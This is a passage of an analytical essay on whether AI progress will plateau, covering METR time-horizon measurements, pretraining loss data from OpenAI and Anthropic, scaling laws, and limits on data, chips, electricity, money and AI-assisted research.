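Time horizons have no maximum in theory, but METR can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. Its test set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

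In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR found that growth was still exponential in the months when, according to Ge and colleagues' second model, it was starting to flatten.

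In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but nobody knows how difficulty rises with length among the new, longer tasks. If it rises steeply at some length, time horizons will stall there even though models are still improving, and a forecaster could mistake the stall for a plateau in AI progress.

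The opposite error is also possible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that month-long projects usually divide into shorter pieces. Once models can reliably do a week's work, teams of them might complete much longer projects, and horizons would then rise sharply even if no single model were much better.

### Judgement and real work

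METR also tested judgement in its November update, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

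Models' results on this measure were poor but improving, so they don't show a plateau. METR rated the evaluation designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two ratings a year apart can't establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), makes the strongest case that the charts mislead. Naam compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and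 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes, shorter than the 25 minutes that GPT-5 managed on METR's tasks a year earlier.

Part of the gap comes from his benchmark figures, which are extrapolated from Epoch's index, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the range where METR considered its original tasks reliable. Some of the jobs employees give an AI may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap, and METR had warned of something like it. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that can't be graded by a program. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

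Whether the gap points to a plateau depends on whether it is growing. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons roughly do, they would stay about 20 months behind. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than that, so the delay is lengthening. His evidence is only four months of OpenAI's data, from June to October.

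OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a more encouraging comparison over a longer period. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff may have been assigning harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The length of a real task may therefore be a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

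### How soon would a plateau show?

Because AI is improving so quickly, a sudden stop should be much easier to detect than one in crop yields. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months, METR measures one leading model a month, and each measurement is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. The method used earlier for wheat would then need 11 monthly measurements for an 80% chance of detecting a complete stop, and 18 for the same chance of detecting a halving of the pace.

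These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old trend is known exactly and that errors are independent, even though every model attempts the same tasks. They also require a supply of tasks that the best models can't yet do. Once models can do every task in a test, no number of measurements on it would show whether AI had plateaued. For work that depends on judgement, where the trend itself is unclear, a plateau could go unnoticed for much longer.

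### Forecasts of AI have mostly been too low

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks of Opus 4.6's release in February, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours.

Her error was typical. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd counted himself among those who were wrong, because he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and models reached 94% by September.

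Eighteen months is a short period, and forecasters who read the same research tend to make the same mistakes, so the low forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. As with life expectancy, these forecasts are a better reason to distrust the forecasters' methods than to expect the trend to last.

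## Are the inputs to AI progress running out?

Measurements of AI can show whether progress has slowed, but forecasting a slowdown requires looking at what drives that progress. Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power ("compute") and more data, an approach known as scaling. Since 2022, critics have repeatedly said that scaling was nearing its limits.

### Scaling laws

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. The usual score is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it, then average the results. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and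 at 60% the loss is 0.51.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of compute. With a floor, which later researchers added, the relationship is

loss = E + a · C^(−b)

Here C is compute, a and b are constants, and E is the floor, the loss that remains because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. The table shows what that exponent implies if the reducible loss starts at 1.

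| Compute | Reducible loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. From the start, each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. The curve therefore has no inflection point, and diminishing returns are not a sign that anything has changed. As long as compute grows fourfold every year, the reducible loss will keep falling by about 7% a year.

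The floor is as hard to estimate as the ceiling of an S-curve. Suppose one curve has no floor and follows 3 · C^(−0.05), where C is compute, while another has a floor of 1 and follows 1 + 2 · C^(−0.078). They stay within about 2% of each other while compute grows a thousandfold, and differ by 12% after a millionfold increase.

Even if we knew the lowest loss a model could reach, we would not know how capable it could become. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

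### Four claims that scaling was ending

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that making models larger would not give them a reliable grasp of meaning or truth. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors at exams and programming, though models still invent facts. Marcus's claim is hard to judge because he did not say what score models would fail to reach, or by when.

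Researchers at Epoch AI made a more specific claim that year, estimating that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, after learning that carefully filtered web pages worked about as well as the books and articles they had counted as high quality, they revised the estimate. They now said that models would be using the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Lithography experts had made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that lens quality would stay the same.

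The third claim came from people close to the industry. In November 2024, news reports said that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model that September, and time horizons grew faster in the following year than they had before.

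The most recent claim that inputs are running short comes from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarizes the panel's report, published on 10 November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the best models costs too much. It expects the next phase of progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

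The panel therefore predicts the end of one approach and names its replacement. It gives no level or date at which AI as a whole would stop improving. It also warns that readers will find the report out of date, and twelve days later OpenAI published figures directly relevant to it.

### What OpenAI's figures showed

Developers rarely disclose their pretraining loss, because it reveals their progress to competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), decided that shared safety standards mattered more than secrecy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he released the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

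Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These rates correspond to annual rises of 2% and 17% in the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR puts it at between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

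The figures show that Sutskever was largely right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Someone watching only pretraining loss would have seen a plateau while overall AI progress was speeding up.

The one exception in those years was Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So the model that set off the reports of a plateau predicted text much better than its predecessors. It was also very large and expensive to run, and OpenAI soon withdrew it from its developer API. Scaling up seems to have worked roughly as the scaling law predicts, but the result was not worth the price to buyers.

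That plateau ended when loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Raschka takes the figures as evidence that pretraining has not levelled off. He would still like to see loss plotted against compute instead of dates, which would show whether OpenAI was using better methods or just larger machines. The sample also contains only code, so if OpenAI put more code into its training data, loss on the sample would fall faster without a similar gain on other text.

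### A burst of progress or a backlog?

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more compute than it had been able to use. In gw's view, any more exciting hypothesis has to explain the evidence better than this one, which METR should have included.

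If gw is right, neither line shows the underlying pace. Loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.04 a year since 2022, about twice the rate of the flat years and a quarter of the recent rate.

Anthropic's data offer a partial check. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared. gw's explanation would predict the smaller speedup at Anthropic, which had not stalled, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's progress accelerated at all.

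Other doubts concern the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

Epoch's index of test scores and a similar one from METR show no break in early 2026, although scores should have bent upwards too if better prediction made models more capable. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note that METR says it reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. They think that models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, as when they reason step by step. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on it and on better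 prediction in different proportions over time.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. They were released eleven months apart, and most of the difference in score came from training after pretraining. The slope of the loss curve was therefore a poor basis for predicting a plateau in AI in 2024, and is a poor basis for predicting a leap now.

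### When could each input run short?

**Data** is the input most likely to be running out already. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and the largest models now train on amounts of the same order of magnitude. The effect on progress depends on whether developers can make up for this limit with better or artificial data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much improvements in data contributed to past progress. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a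 new design did not need new data to work.

If data drives progress and the stock of text has stopped growing, pretraining could stall. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no active reason to expect it. They did not test synthetic data, which the large developers use widely. Their models were small and had little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so careful data selection may have helped them more than it would help large models. They also measured only efficiency, while much of the work on model design has kept huge training runs from breaking down, which makes it possible to use more compute.

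**Chips** are improving more slowly than AI developers' demand for compute is growing. If compute for the largest models grows fourfold a year and each year's chips are 1.4 times as fast as the last, developers need 2.9 times as many chips every year, or must run them for longer. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip production could sustain this growth for some time, and that by 2030 someone could train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that would reduce the reducible loss by 37%.

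**Electricity** was the tightest limit in the same study. Suppose the largest AI site uses one gigawatt in 2026 and this figure doubles every year. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average, so a single site would need a tenth of that in 5.6 years and all of it in nine. Spreading a training run across several sites avoids overloading one local grid but doesn't reduce the total. Growth at this pace must therefore end by the mid-2030s, and local opposition could end it sooner. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin.

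**Money** could run short at around the same time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, training one model would cost 1% of American output by about 2034. Moore made a similar calculation for chips in 1995, and he was right about spending but too pessimistic about progress.

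Investors may lose patience long before then. The AI100 panel says that investment in data centres and chips has already passed that of earlier booms but does not yet show up in economic statistics or companies' returns, and that "AI is not yet paying its way". A developer that can't raise money for its next model is limited even if there is plenty of electricity.

By these estimates, no input except perhaps data will limit AI progress before 2030, but all of them will within about a decade. The estimates from 2024 are old for this field, and rising prices could slow developers sooner. But even if the estimate of electricity supply is off by a factor of ten, the date of the limit would move by only a little over three years.

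### Reinforcement learning

When pretraining stalled at OpenAI, progress came instead from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The acceleration that Epoch AI found began around the time developers started to use more RL, train models to reason at length, and let them use more compute on each question. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

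Newsroom America reports that RL is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. RL may also do little for skills that developers have not trained. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and suggests that developers have not focused RL on such conditions.

Part of the gain from RL may also be impossible to repeat. If a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, it can increase RL compute a hundredfold by making the two equal. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole budget. A forecaster who extended the trend from the period of catching up would be treating a one-time change in the allocation of compute as if it could continue.

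### AI that speeds up AI research

The third source of progress is AI's own contribution to research. The best evidence on it is METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic, which measured progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

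According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own.

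The blogger nostalgebraist gives a sceptical account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, before AI assistants could plausibly have been the cause, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, Anthropic's acceleration could simply be the gain from RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this account, and METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current pace to AI.

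If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better methods that get more from each unit of compute. Suppose the two used to grow equally fast. If training compute keeps its old pace, doubling capability's growth rate requires the multipliers to grow three times as fast as before, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If the multipliers had been growing twice as fast as training compute, they would need to grow only 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty.

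Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

research output = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

With no extra compute, doubling the output then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Some Anthropic staff reported a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight.

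Cotra's argument implies that as good ideas get harder to find, the help from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. If AI assistants stopped getting better, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace. But if they improve quickly enough, each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of this loop gives AI far beyond human ability within a year.

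Limited compute may slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the study is evidence against the most extreme version of this view, in which extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster. But the evidence doesn't rule out that compute could limit progress to several times today's pace, which he finds more plausible. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

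Some better methods also show their value only in very large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs that are 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose such gains as well. Davidson expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

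### Which signs of a plateau are present?

The table applies the five signs that came before earlier plateaus to AI at the end of 2026.

| Sign | Present? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit close at hand | Not for capability; within about a decade for inputs | Floor of the loss unknown; electricity cannot keep doubling past the mid-2030s |
| Effort rising faster than results | Yes | Ten times the compute for 11% less reducible loss; perhaps ten times the research labour for twice the pace |
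| Next step too expensive | Possibly | GPT-4.5 cost too much to run; investment has yet to pay off |
| No successor ready | No | RL in wide use; AI-assisted research under way |
| Designers turning to other goals | It was in 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI moved from larger models to reasoning, then resumed progress in pretraining |

Rising research effort is the clearest sign that a technology will level off, but also the least informative. Chip density kept growing for forty years while research effort rose, and progress under AI scaling laws has required rising effort from the beginning. The turn to reasoning was more like stacking flash memory in layers than adding platters to hard drives, because it improved the measure that buyers cared about.

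Cost deserves the most attention. Steam power and supersonic airliners levelled off when the next step cost more than buyers would pay, and the same happened to a single AI model, GPT-4.5. Whether it will happen to AI in general depends on revenue as much as on engineering. AI-assisted research could help by getting more out of the same compute, but developers would then be relying on a new source of progress whose effect outsiders can't yet check.

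A shortage of money or power would probably slow AI gradually. In Cotra's simple model, growth in training compute now accounts for about a quarter of the progress at a company progressing at twice its old pace. If training compute stopped growing, progress would immediately slow by about a quarter, and it would slow further later if compute for experiments also stopped growing. The method used earlier for time horizons would need about 28 monthly measurements to detect the initial slowdown.
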